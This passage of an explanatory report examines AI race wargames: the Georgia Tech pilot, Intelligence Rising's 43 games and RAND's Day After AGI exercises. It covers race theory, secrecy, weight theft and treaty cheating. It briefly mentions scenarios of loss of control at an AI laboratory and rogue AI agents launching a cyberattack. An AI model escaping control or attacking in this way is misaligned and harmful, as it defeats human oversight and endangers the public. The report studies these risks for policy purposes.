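# Simulating an AI arms race: how profit motives and control of information affect competition between states and developers

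## What an AI race simulation is, and why profit and information are suspected of speeding the race

In an AI race simulation, people or language models play the governments and companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence. The organisers write a scenario, let the players decide how to act in it, and record what happens. On 4 April 2025, the AI Safety Initiative, a student group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran a half-day simulation with the university's Model UN. Parv Mahajan directed it, and faculty members played the roles.

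Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a game whose players represented major governments, corporations and other organisations, including the developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers are companies or laboratories that build the most capable AI systems. Divjot Kaur had written a stream of simulated press releases and intelligence reports, in which AI improved quickly while the players faced a possible bioattack, cyberattacks and rising tension between states. In one scenario, the players received a preliminary World Health Organization report of AI-enabled pathogens spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China closed the country's borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, which confused the rest of the world and unsettled the economy in the game. Mahajan said he could not possibly have foreseen this reaction. The player representing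 OpenAI used the line "A free Taiwan is a fee Taiwan" to push for military contracts as tension over Taiwan grew.

The exercise closed with a discussion of how profit motives might distort access to information and accelerate an AI arms race, but it did not measure these effects. Georgia Tech describes a single pilot. Without a second run in which the companies had nothing to sell, or in which everyone read the same intelligence, nobody can say whether the crisis would have gone differently. The OpenAI player was presumably an academic guessing at what a company would do. The account also comes from the organisers. Mahajan posted it, and Georgia Tech later published an edited version that left out the military contracts episode. Still, the suspicion that commercial reward and restricted information both speed up the race is specific enough to test.

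### How the exercises work

A wargame is any simulation of conflict or competition in which players' decisions change what happens next. RAND Europe, the European arm of the nonprofit research organisation RAND, describes its games as having several independent decision makers who compete to achieve goals, under a set of rules, in a context that changes as they interact. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based wargame that usually takes a few hours. The games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, for instance, typically had ten to 16 players and lasted two hours.

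Each player or team gets a role and, in most designs, a briefing on the goals, assets and knowledge of the organisation they represent. The game is played in turns, each covering a period of time in the scenario. During a turn, teams discuss their options internally, negotiate with other teams and choose their moves. Some moves are public, such as announcing a treaty or releasing a product. Teams report secret moves, such as stealing a rival's software, only to the facilitator, who runs the exercise. In many games, the facilitator also decides whether a move succeeds (by rule, by dice or by judgement) and what each team learns about it. After the last turn, the players step out of their roles and explain what they did in a debrief. Georgia Tech's discussion of profit took place at this stage.

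A moderator's rulings can affect a simulation as much as the players' choices. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI and geopolitics, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The ruling may well be sound geopolitics, but it came from the moderator's picture of the world and shouldn't be counted as a finding about how governments behave.

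Organisers also decide how much information the players get. Four days after the Georgia Tech exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran one in Washington with players representing the CIA, the State Department, China and others. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the central problem as ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The designers wrote this uncertainty into the scenario, so the players had to act before they knew what was true.

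Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI laboratories also run Pentagon-style war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products.

### Which games can support a claim about causes

What people can learn from a game depends on the question its designers start from. In *Getting the Most Out of Your Wargame*, Bartels (2016) advised officials who commission games that broad, open questions tend to identify areas for further analysis, while focused questions more often lead to specific hypotheses. She later distinguished four purposes that a policy game can have.

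A game may explore a system, with players discussing how the parts of a problem fit together and organisers using the discussion to list possible mechanisms. The Georgia Tech exercise is closest to this type. A game may also compare conditions by running similar groups through versions of the same scenario that differ in one respect. It may look for new options, in which case one good idea from one player is enough to make the game worthwhile. Or it may evaluate a decision by testing an existing plan with players.

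Of these, only comparing conditions can support a causal claim. To test whether profit speeds a race, an organiser could randomly split twenty groups in half. One half would get company briefings that reward market share, and the other half would get briefings that do not. She would keep everything else the same and count how often the companies cut testing short. A difference between the halves would be evidence about the effect of profit, though the facilitator would have to rule the same way in every room, and ten groups on each side is still a small sample. An evaluation game can show that a plan broke down under pressure, but it can't show whether the plan made things better or worse unless some groups play without it.

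Few exercises meet this standard, and some scholars doubt that they should try. *Wargaming research* argues that experimental standards strip wargames of most of their unique features. The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford that is building an open archive of wargames, takes the middle position that games can reveal how and why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen in a crisis.

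### What an AI race is

An AI race is competition in which each party tries to reach a level of AI capability first and is tempted to spend less on safety to do so. Two companies that compete hard but test their systems as thoroughly as they would alone are not racing in this sense. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a mathematical study of such contests between states, also centres on the willingness to cut corners on safety to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat racing as giving up some safety for competitive advantage.

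Both companies and states can race one another. Scholars of international relations explain races between states with the security dilemma, in which one country's effort to make itself safer looks like a threat to its neighbour, who responds in kind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect this dynamic to be intense for AI, since some people believe that the first country to build a system far more intelligent than humans could dominate the world. They also doubt that the race between states is fully under way, because China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A critique in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US–China race a fiction in significant respects, because the existing race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States.

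### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the argument about AI races uses a simple mathematical model that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. Applied to AI, the model has two developers, A and B, who each choose once whether to develop carefully or fast, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented. In each pair, the first number is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

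| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A is fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful. "Fast, fast" is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did.

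The result depends on the payoff of 5 for going fast alone. Suppose the risk of disaster reduces that payoff to 2. A now does better to be careful if B is careful (3 against 2), but still does better to be fast if B is fast (1 against 0). The game then has two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both are fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and argue that the race to superintelligence is one. The LessWrong essay *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the usual label.

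The difference affects how sure A must be that B will be careful before being careful is A's better choice. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B being careful, and let *w* be the value to A of going fast alone. On average, being careful is worth 3*q* to A, and going fast is worth *wq* + (1 − *q*). When *w* is 2, being careful is better for A if *q* is above one half. When *w* is 2.5, *q* must be above two-thirds. When *w* is 3, going fast is at least as good even if A is certain that B will be careful, and when *w* is 5, as in the original table, going fast is strictly better at every *q*.

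Profit affects the race through *w* and information through *q*. A bigger commercial prize raises the amount of trust that restraint requires, and secrecy makes that trust harder to establish. But information about B's plans can change A's choice only when *w* is below 3. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, A would go fast even if it knew exactly what B planned to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gets the same result from a fuller model, in which two countries have identical information about the rewards and risks and still race whenever the reward for being first is large enough. A race can therefore happen without secrecy, though secrecy could still make it worse.

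### How profit might speed the race

The chain of cause from profit to speed has several links, and they need not all hold.

Profit is suspected of speeding the race because companies expect a reward for being first. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards and access to new markets among the advantages, and cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, though a winning company would keep only part of that. The more of the market a company expects to lose by arriving second, the more it has to lose from each extra month of testing. Abraham and colleagues also mention that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks and described this as necessary to win.

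Revenue from models sold before AGI adds to the pressure to move quickly, because it pays for the chips and staff needed to build the next model. A company that releases a model three months before its rival collects three months' more revenue and starts its next model with more money. Revenue can also encourage slower development if careful work earns more per year than hurried work, either because customers pay more for reliable systems or because a hasty release ends in an expensive accident.

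Investors pay now for profits they expect later, so a company that has raised money by promising AGI soon risks losing its next round of funding to a competitor if it pauses. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) connects this pressure to talk of an arms race between states, which, it argues, serves to justify aggressive investment and turns developers into strategic assets. Its example is Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project backed by technology companies and President Trump.

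A government that believes it is in an AI race needs its developers as strategic assets, so they can bargain for contracts or lighter regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI and other companies have opposed specific rules, such as those on copyright, by arguing that the rules would damage America's prospects against China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes the critique that many of the most prominent people who promote the race story stand to gain from it directly. Their claims therefore need careful checking, though they may still be true.

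There are also reasons to expect profit to slow the race, or at least to have little effect on it. Abraham and colleagues point out that a company in second place may benefit from the leader's work, and if copying is cheap enough, the prize for being first shrinks. They add that minor accidents could cause a public backlash and stall development. Some economic research also finds that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls.

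### How restricted information might speed the race

Information control means withholding or selectively releasing what others need to judge capabilities, risks or incidents. It produces information asymmetry, in which one party, such as a developer, knows much more than another, such as its government. Information control and asymmetry could affect the speed of the race through at least four practices.

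- **Rivals hide their progress from each other.** Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so that two countries can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. A government that cannot see its rival's position may assume the worst and accelerate. The rival sees the acceleration and does likewise.
- **Companies withhold from governments.** An official who learns about a dangerous capability only when the developer chooses to report it cannot judge whether development should slow down, and in practice the developer sets the pace. One of the recommendations from RAND's *Infinite Potential* games was that governments build the capacity to evaluate advanced systems themselves and stop relying on the laboratories' own reports.
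- **Governments classify what they know.** Classification may keep useful knowledge from a rival. It also prevents outside researchers from challenging a claim that the rival is about to win, and a rival who notices that a programme has gone quiet may draw alarming conclusions.
- **States steal what they cannot see or build.** The obvious target is a system's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, since whoever copies them has the system. A theft shrinks the leader's lead overnight, and the leader may respond with more secrecy and more haste.

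Each of these practices could also slow the race. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, and a lead that won't last is worth less effort to win. Rendall and colleagues also argue that racing promotes secrecy. If it does, finding that the fastest developers are the most secretive would not by itself show that secrecy made them fast.

Openness might accelerate a race. A published method lets laggards catch up, and a leader with rivals close behind has less time to spend on safety. Public proof of a breakthrough can also alarm a government that was content not to compete. But openness is a main part of one proposal for slowing down, *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2040* proposes making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up while humanity delays superintelligence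 until 2040, so it doesn't test what openness would do without a delay.

A controlled experiment offers slight evidence that people can behave less safely when they see a rival clearly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and had them choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but each Unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The groups differed only in the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

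The results did not support the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often under a maximum risk of 60% as under 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most robust was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 1.8, with the other factors at their baseline. People who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

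These patterns are exploratory, and they come from volunteers playing for smaller stakes than a company or a state would face. The researchers also kept the competitive structure of the game the same throughout, and players could see and respond to their opponent's previous move. No group played without that information, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether hiding a rival's unsafe choice would have calmed the players or made them assume the rival was acting unsafely.

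## Intelligence Rising: 43 games between governments and technology companies

In Intelligence Rising, the game from TIME's Paris session, each team decides every turn whether to do its research in public or in secret, whereas the volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could always see what their opponent had just done. The company teams also negotiate with governments that can regulate them, hire them or take them over. The game therefore includes both suspected causes of a faster race, the reward for winning and the control of information.

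Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea for the game after joining a three-person role-play about the future of AI in Oxford in 2017. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, that session "did not end well". In early versions of Avin's game, players picked their roles and could try anything. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox had held more than 30 events by the time their paper *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) described a version with fixed teams and rules for AI research.

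Most of the evidence comes from later games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Futures*, draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. The 2024 preprint has nearly the same text plus an executive summary.

### How a turn works

A standard game has four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play technology companies, typically an American one such as Alphabet (Google's parent) or Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. A session takes about four hours. Each turn stands for two years, and games often cover ten to fourteen years, which makes five to seven turns. A turn goes like this:

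1. The teams negotiate. They can propose treaties, offer contracts or make threats.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. It might recruit foreign researchers, tax a company, blockade a port or hack a rival. Because there are only two, a government that spends one on misinformation and the other on an election has none left for anything else in those two years.
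3. Each team divides its AI research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones. It can pay for basic research that unlocks the next level, for products, or for safety technologies.
4. A team can mark its policy actions or its research as secret. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen.
5. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once.

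Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power (the ability to hack and to resist hacking). The facilitator compares the teams' scores, and often rolls dice, to decide whether an action succeeds. The facilitator also tracks global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, and introduces "concerns", which are harmful effects of new AI products. Teams can spend actions on reducing these effects. A US election takes place every second turn, and its result depends on a dice roll and events in the game.

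The technology tree has four levels. A team that reaches the fourth can build radically transformative AI, which has effects on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution. This can be either AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, or a wide collection of separate AI services.

Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everyone loses. A government can also win by building up soft, hard or cyber power, so it need not be the first to reach the fourth level. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, the facilitator judges how safe the system is likely to be, and a dice roll then determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system ruins the ending for all of them. Even when the teams had agreed to slow down and nobody had cheated, the ending typically still depended on a roll.

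### Who played and what the facilitators wrote down

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated the 43 games, sometimes together. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players each. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with eight to 12 players. University courses arranged seven of these, think tanks and other non-governmental organisations another seven, student groups and non-academic training courses six each, and AI companies four. Insurance companies, academic groups and others arranged the rest.

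The players were well informed. In at least ten games, more than half worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. The players were also mostly Western. Twenty-one games were for groups in Britain and seven for groups in the United States. Eight were fully remote, and none of the other seven was in China.

The dates of the games also affect what we can learn from them about profit. Of the 43 games listed in the article's appendix, 27 took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so most of the people who played AI executives were imagining a business that barely existed yet.

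After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form about what had happened, but only 17 of the 43 games have one. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. The findings draw on these records and the facilitators' memories. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave the three facilitators the forms from the games they had each run. They listed their observations independently, then sorted them into groups together.

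The findings are therefore recollections, with frequencies such as "in most games" or "quite a few", so a reader cannot tell whether "most" means 25 games or 40. The forms asked facilitators to rank how prominent 11 themes had been, including espionage and agreements between states, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not publish a tally. The facilitators may also have remembered games with dramatic endings more readily. They acknowledge that they regularly exchanged lessons while the games were going on, so their three accounts aren't fully independent.

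### How the companies treated safety

Company teams spent much of their negotiating time persuading governments, sometimes including the rival government, that safety mattered. Companies also put research capacity into safety projects, occasionally together, or set up joint safety organisations with governments. However, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* quotes the game's developers as describing firms "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally".

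Neglect of safety was worst near the end of the games. Companies trying to reach the fourth level put most of their research capacity, openly or secretly, into the basic research needed to get there. Some ignored safety until they had almost reached that level, then hurried to develop the missing safety technologies and urged the other teams to help. Others tried to persuade governments to pay for safety research, or to organise a shared investment so that no company had to bear the cost alone.

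Asking governments to pay for safety work is not necessarily cynical. A company that uses research capacity for safety has less left for reaching the next level, so if it does this alone, it falls behind its competitors. But everyone loses if any deployed system is unsafe, so companies that do no safety work still benefit from work done by others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that agreements to share safety research are worth having even if some parties contribute less than their share.

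It is harder to say whether profit caused this behaviour. The companies had budgets and could sell products, but they also had victory conditions, and a team that wants to win will hurry even if there is no money in it. Avin and colleagues had already noticed in 2020 that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when the value of the next advance was unclear and earlier ones had proved destabilising. This looks more like a habit of players given a technology tree than a response to commercial reward.

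Commercial motives were clearest in the companies' dealings with the US government. American companies often wanted something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation. In quite a few games, they agreed to develop lethal autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. Companies often objected to such weapons, but many times the research went ahead in secret as part of a bargain. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

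Investors have no role in the game, so it can't test whether they would deter a company from pausing. The companies in these 43 games were very large and had large cash reserves. Startups appeared only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that small startups were developing the most innovative AI.

### How the governments joined in

In some games, only companies raced each other, usually because governments let them act freely and ignored the risks. In most games, states competed through their companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority, states competed directly. To do so, they often had to nationalise a company first, because companies had more research capacity.

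When neither the American nor the Chinese government intervened, American companies were more likely to reach the fourth level first, often without having dealt with safety. China sometimes responded violently. Nationalisation gave the best chance of a good ending, especially when combined with an international agreement, because it put competing developers under one authority. But the governments that took over companies were also trying to win, and few games had such an agreement.

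In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Some of these attacks were cyber operations to halt or steal the leader's research. In some games the attack was military, and in a few someone used nuclear weapons. A state that expects its rival to dominate the world after deploying the technology may see an attack as self-defence, but attacking usually makes the technology more dangerous. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved an endgame. It destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to deploy before anyone could stop them.

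Milder measures had similar but smaller effects. When China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, for example, AI research in the United States slowed but did not stop, and the US response further reduced global stability.

### Why nobody waited at the end, although earlier pauses helped

In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait. No team in the 43 games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing development before the fourth level frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe.

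These reports describe decisions at different points in the game. A team that pauses early still has turns left for safety research, and its rivals do not yet have a finished system. By the time the facilitator asks about deployment, the system is ready, the game is nearly over, and another team may be deploying in the same turn. A team that waits at that point gives up its chance to win without affecting the other team's system.

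As a hypothetical example, suppose two companies reach the fourth level in the final turn, and each system has a 70% chance of being safe, independently of the other. If both deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If one company waits, the chance of a good ending rises to 70%, but that company lets its rival win and still faces a 30% chance of disaster. If both had instead paused two turns earlier and used the time to make each system 95% likely to be safe, the chance that both are safe would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and either company could still win.

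An early pause is therefore better for everyone, but it requires each company to believe that the other will keep to it. That trust is hard to establish late in the game, because the teams have usually spent hours hacking and deceiving one another.

Nobody waited, which is more striking because many of the players already cared about AI risk and might be expected to delay more willingly than the average executive. But a player who deploys an unsafe system loses only a game, and after four hours people probably also want to see the dice rolled. Some teams may also have thought their system was safe enough. Real companies, some of which paused work in 2026, have employees and customers with views of their own, and the game has no teams for them.

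The evidence that pauses help is weaker. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic". A group that agrees to pause is probably good at cooperating in other ways too, which would improve its results with or without the pause. The facilitator also judges how safe each system is before the dice roll. A facilitator who believes that pauses make AI safer will presumably give better odds to teams that paused, so the results would reflect that belief.

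### Public research, secret research and theft

When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. After a public breakthrough in basic research, several companies could put their capacity into building the final system at the same time, and more than one team often reached the fourth level in the last turn. Openness shortened the leader's lead and increased the number of systems that had to be safe. It could also prompt an attack, since a runner-up might learn from published research how close the leader was to building the final system.

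When companies kept their research secret, players competed by hacking. Rivals could not openly copy a hidden project, so both sides' chances often depended on whether the rivals could break into it. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the US government and Microsoft jointly hack a secret Tencent project to develop and deploy the final system. States also used older methods, such as bribing employees of foreign AI companies.

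Theft of model weights or of the methods behind them was among the most common events in the games. Surprisingly often, one bloc was ahead in AI research late in the game while the other was ahead in cyber power and could steal the leader's weights or methods. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their cyber power for defence, but the defence could still fail on a dice roll. Players who had spent the whole game building a lead were frequently surprised to lose it in the last turn or two.

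Publishing led to a race almost every time, but the games can't show whether openness is worse than secrecy. Teams chose whether to hide their research, so the secretive games may have differed from the open ones in other ways, such as how much the players trusted each other. There is also no figure for how often a race broke out when research was secret. The mathematical models described later can change what rivals know while keeping everything else the same.

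Secrecy could also make the race riskier without making it faster. Some teams withheld safety research because publishing it might have revealed how their systems worked. Others lacked the time or skill to apply published safety research. As a result, teams could enter the endgame with very different levels of safety, and uncertainty about the state of safety research added to the instability.

States that built up hard power sometimes caused less instability than states that built up cyber power, which supports the idea that hidden capabilities alarm people more than visible ones. Rivals can see troops and ships, so they can judge the size of the threat and respond to it. Teams could accumulate cyber power privately, and their rivals might discover it only when it was used against them. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer a second explanation: many players seemed to think that using cyber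 power broke fewer norms. If so, players may have used it more readily because it felt less like war, and secrecy would be only part of the reason it was destabilising.

Governments also lacked information about their own developers. They usually reacted to the harms of the last generation of AI while companies were building the next. Government teams might still be discussing misinformation and data governance when a company was close to the fourth level. Rigorous audits would have helped, but teams rarely prioritized them. In some games, a government took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other goals, while companies went on to develop AI beyond what the early policy had anticipated.

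### Treaties and secret defection

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final system jointly. In those games, the facilitator could use an optional rule called a defection check. He secretly asked each party whether it would comply with the treaty or try to cheat, and told it how easy cheating would be, which depended on how much effort the parties had put into verifying compliance. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity defected.

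Such a party has the most to gain from cheating, because it might finish before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of Microsoft signing a treaty not to advance the frontier until all the safety research is complete, then continuing in secret. The treaty may make cheating more attractive, since a rival that obeys it has stopped competing. Verification makes compliance easier to justify, since it gives each party evidence about whether the others are complying and makes cheating less likely to succeed.

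The defection rate is still weak evidence about real treaties. Teams made few agreements, and the rule prompted every party to consider cheating, including those that had not thought of it. Teams often wrote their agreements in the last minutes of a game, when there was no time to work out inspections. The best endings came when players recognised the danger early, spent years of game time building trust and then agreed on rigorous verification. Real negotiators would have years to do this, though they would also have more to lose if the other side cheated.

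### A composite endgame

The following endgame combines events that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report from different games, with invented details to connect them.

It is the second-to-last turn, and global stability has fallen to 3. Alphabet leads in AI research, while China and Tencent, whose players have worked together since the first turn, lead in cyber power. The two governments have just signed a treaty, with both companies' support, not to build radically transformative AI until the safety research is finished. They have agreed on inspections in principle but not on who will carry them out.

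The facilitator asks each team privately whether it will comply with the treaty. Alphabet decides to cheat. It announces a large safety project, which pleases the US government, and secretly puts most of its research capacity into the fourth level. China, which has been hacking Alphabet for several turns, discovers the secret research. Its players now believe that the United States never meant to keep the treaty, although the US team knew nothing about Alphabet's plan.

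In the final turn, China and Tencent launch a joint operation to steal Alphabet's work. Alphabet and the US government pool their cyber power to stop them, but the attackers win the dice roll. Both blocs can now build the system. The governments try to negotiate a new deal in the remaining ten minutes but can't agree on who would deploy first. Both companies rush to add the safety technologies they had put off.

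The facilitator asks Alphabet's players whether they want to delay deploying their system. They point out that Tencent won't delay, and they deploy. Tencent's players also deploy, giving the same reason. Alphabet's system passes its safety roll but Tencent's fails, and the facilitator describes a catastrophe.

Each decision in this sequence is understandable given the player's position. Alphabet's secrecy gave China a reason to distrust the United States, and the theft led to two risky deployments instead of one. Profit played little part, since the players would have done much the same if Alphabet had been a government laboratory with the same victory conditions.

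### How much the designers decided in advance

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped design the game, ran the sessions, interpreted the results and wrote the article. They point out that this lets them push the story in particular directions, knowingly or not. Some of the findings also follow directly from the rules.

Governments were slow in the games partly because of the rules. The designers wrote the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Each government could take only two policy actions every two years, so it was likely to fall behind. Government players could still have used their actions better, and the facilitators were struck by how rarely they did. The games do not show that real governments would be as slow, since real ministries can work on more than two things at once.

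In the games, China could nationalise companies more easily than the United States could. When a US team tried it, the facilitator typically required extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. This difference came from the facilitator, not the players, though it may reflect American politics fairly.

The designers also made AI progress deliberately fast. In 2020, Avin and colleagues described the sped-up timeline as a limitation and said they explained it to players in every debrief. They had chosen it partly for drama and partly because they could not stage 2050 politics realistically. By 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that the pace had proved surprisingly accurate, "to our chagrin". The fast pace still favours the companies, because governments have fewer turns in which to respond.

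The findings about China call for particular caution because most players were from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritize safety and to behave more predictably than those acting as the US government, and the companies came across as less responsible than either government. The players may have portrayed China as cautious and unified because they knew little about its internal disagreements. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, which weakens the finding that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually disruptive.

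Other behaviour depended less on the rules. The Chinese government and company teams sat together, and companies praised safety in public but neglected it in private, though nobody told them to do either. Teams also repeatedly declined when facilitators gave them the choice to delay deployment. Other game designers should try to reproduce these findings first, using different rules and players with no particular interest in AI risk.

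Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict what people will do. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices were bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted did much better. Those forecasts could be compared with actual decisions, but no government or company has yet faced the choices at the end of Intelligence Rising, so its players' decisions can't yet be checked in the same way.

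### The missing participant study and the newer games

The players' own accounts would be a useful check on the facilitators' memories. CSER says the game's evaluators survey participants before and after the exercise, and that publications based on these surveys will appear shortly. The 2024 preprint names a forthcoming study by Mani and others, which does not appear to have been published as of October 2026. The version in *Futures* no longer names that study but mentions separate research with surveys and interviews. Surveys could show, for instance, whether the teams that deployed thought their systems were safe, or deployed because they expected a rival to do so.

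Little has been published about more recent games either. When Axios interviewed Gruetzemacher in March 2025, the companies in the game included OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. He said race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", but gave no results from new sessions.

In 2023, the designers also introduced a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with this feature from their analysis. Comparing the two versions could help show whether governments fell behind because players ran out of policy ideas or because the companies were too fast.

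## RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises: how a government decides with partial information

Governments in Intelligence Rising usually fell behind the companies. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises start on the day the US government finds out how far behind it is, with players advising the president about a crisis that has already begun. The exercises have no dice rolls or winners, so the rules themselves give players no reason to rush.

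RAND used the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation, and then information warfare, before applying it to AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise in which senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries worked through an invented cyber crisis. The AGI exercises belong to RAND's Infinite Potential platform, a set of scenarios that share a format.

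### How a session works

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain the format in detail. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of the office they have been given, but they needn't imitate anyone who has held it, and they don't have to prepare. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. A two-hour session goes like this:

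1. An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and they ask questions.
2. The players discuss what the crisis means for national security, compare courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president.
3. A second briefing moves the story forward, usually for the worse, and the players make new recommendations.
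4. The players look back at their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

The second briefing doesn't depend on what the players recommended after the first. In Robot Insurgency, for example, every group learned in the second turn that rogue AI agents had carried out a cyberattack, no matter how it had advised the president to respond. A session can therefore show what people in these roles would advise and why, but not whether their advice would have worked.

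Notetakers record the key issues that players' judgments depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the "playbooks" (plans written in advance) that they wanted. RAND analysts then look for common themes across runs. This makes the reports better at explaining what a recommendation depended on than at counting how many players made it. Officials asked in the middle of a crisis which capabilities they wish they had will almost certainly list better intelligence, so the repeated finding that governments need to understand AI better deserves somewhat less weight. Findings about how believing a particular fact changed players' recommendations are more informative.

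When the first after-action report came out in October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per run, an average session had 13 or 14 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds, but published findings cover fewer. One of the larger reports, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, draws on 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. A report on economic disruption also draws on 26 games, and the two sets may overlap, because both reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society.

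Many of the players are not officials. The four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, all 11 players had government experience. In another, 11 of the 12 were analysts, nine of them junior. The exercises therefore reflect partly how officials reason and partly how think tank researchers expect them to reason.

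### Two Moonshots: a Chinese deadline and an American claim

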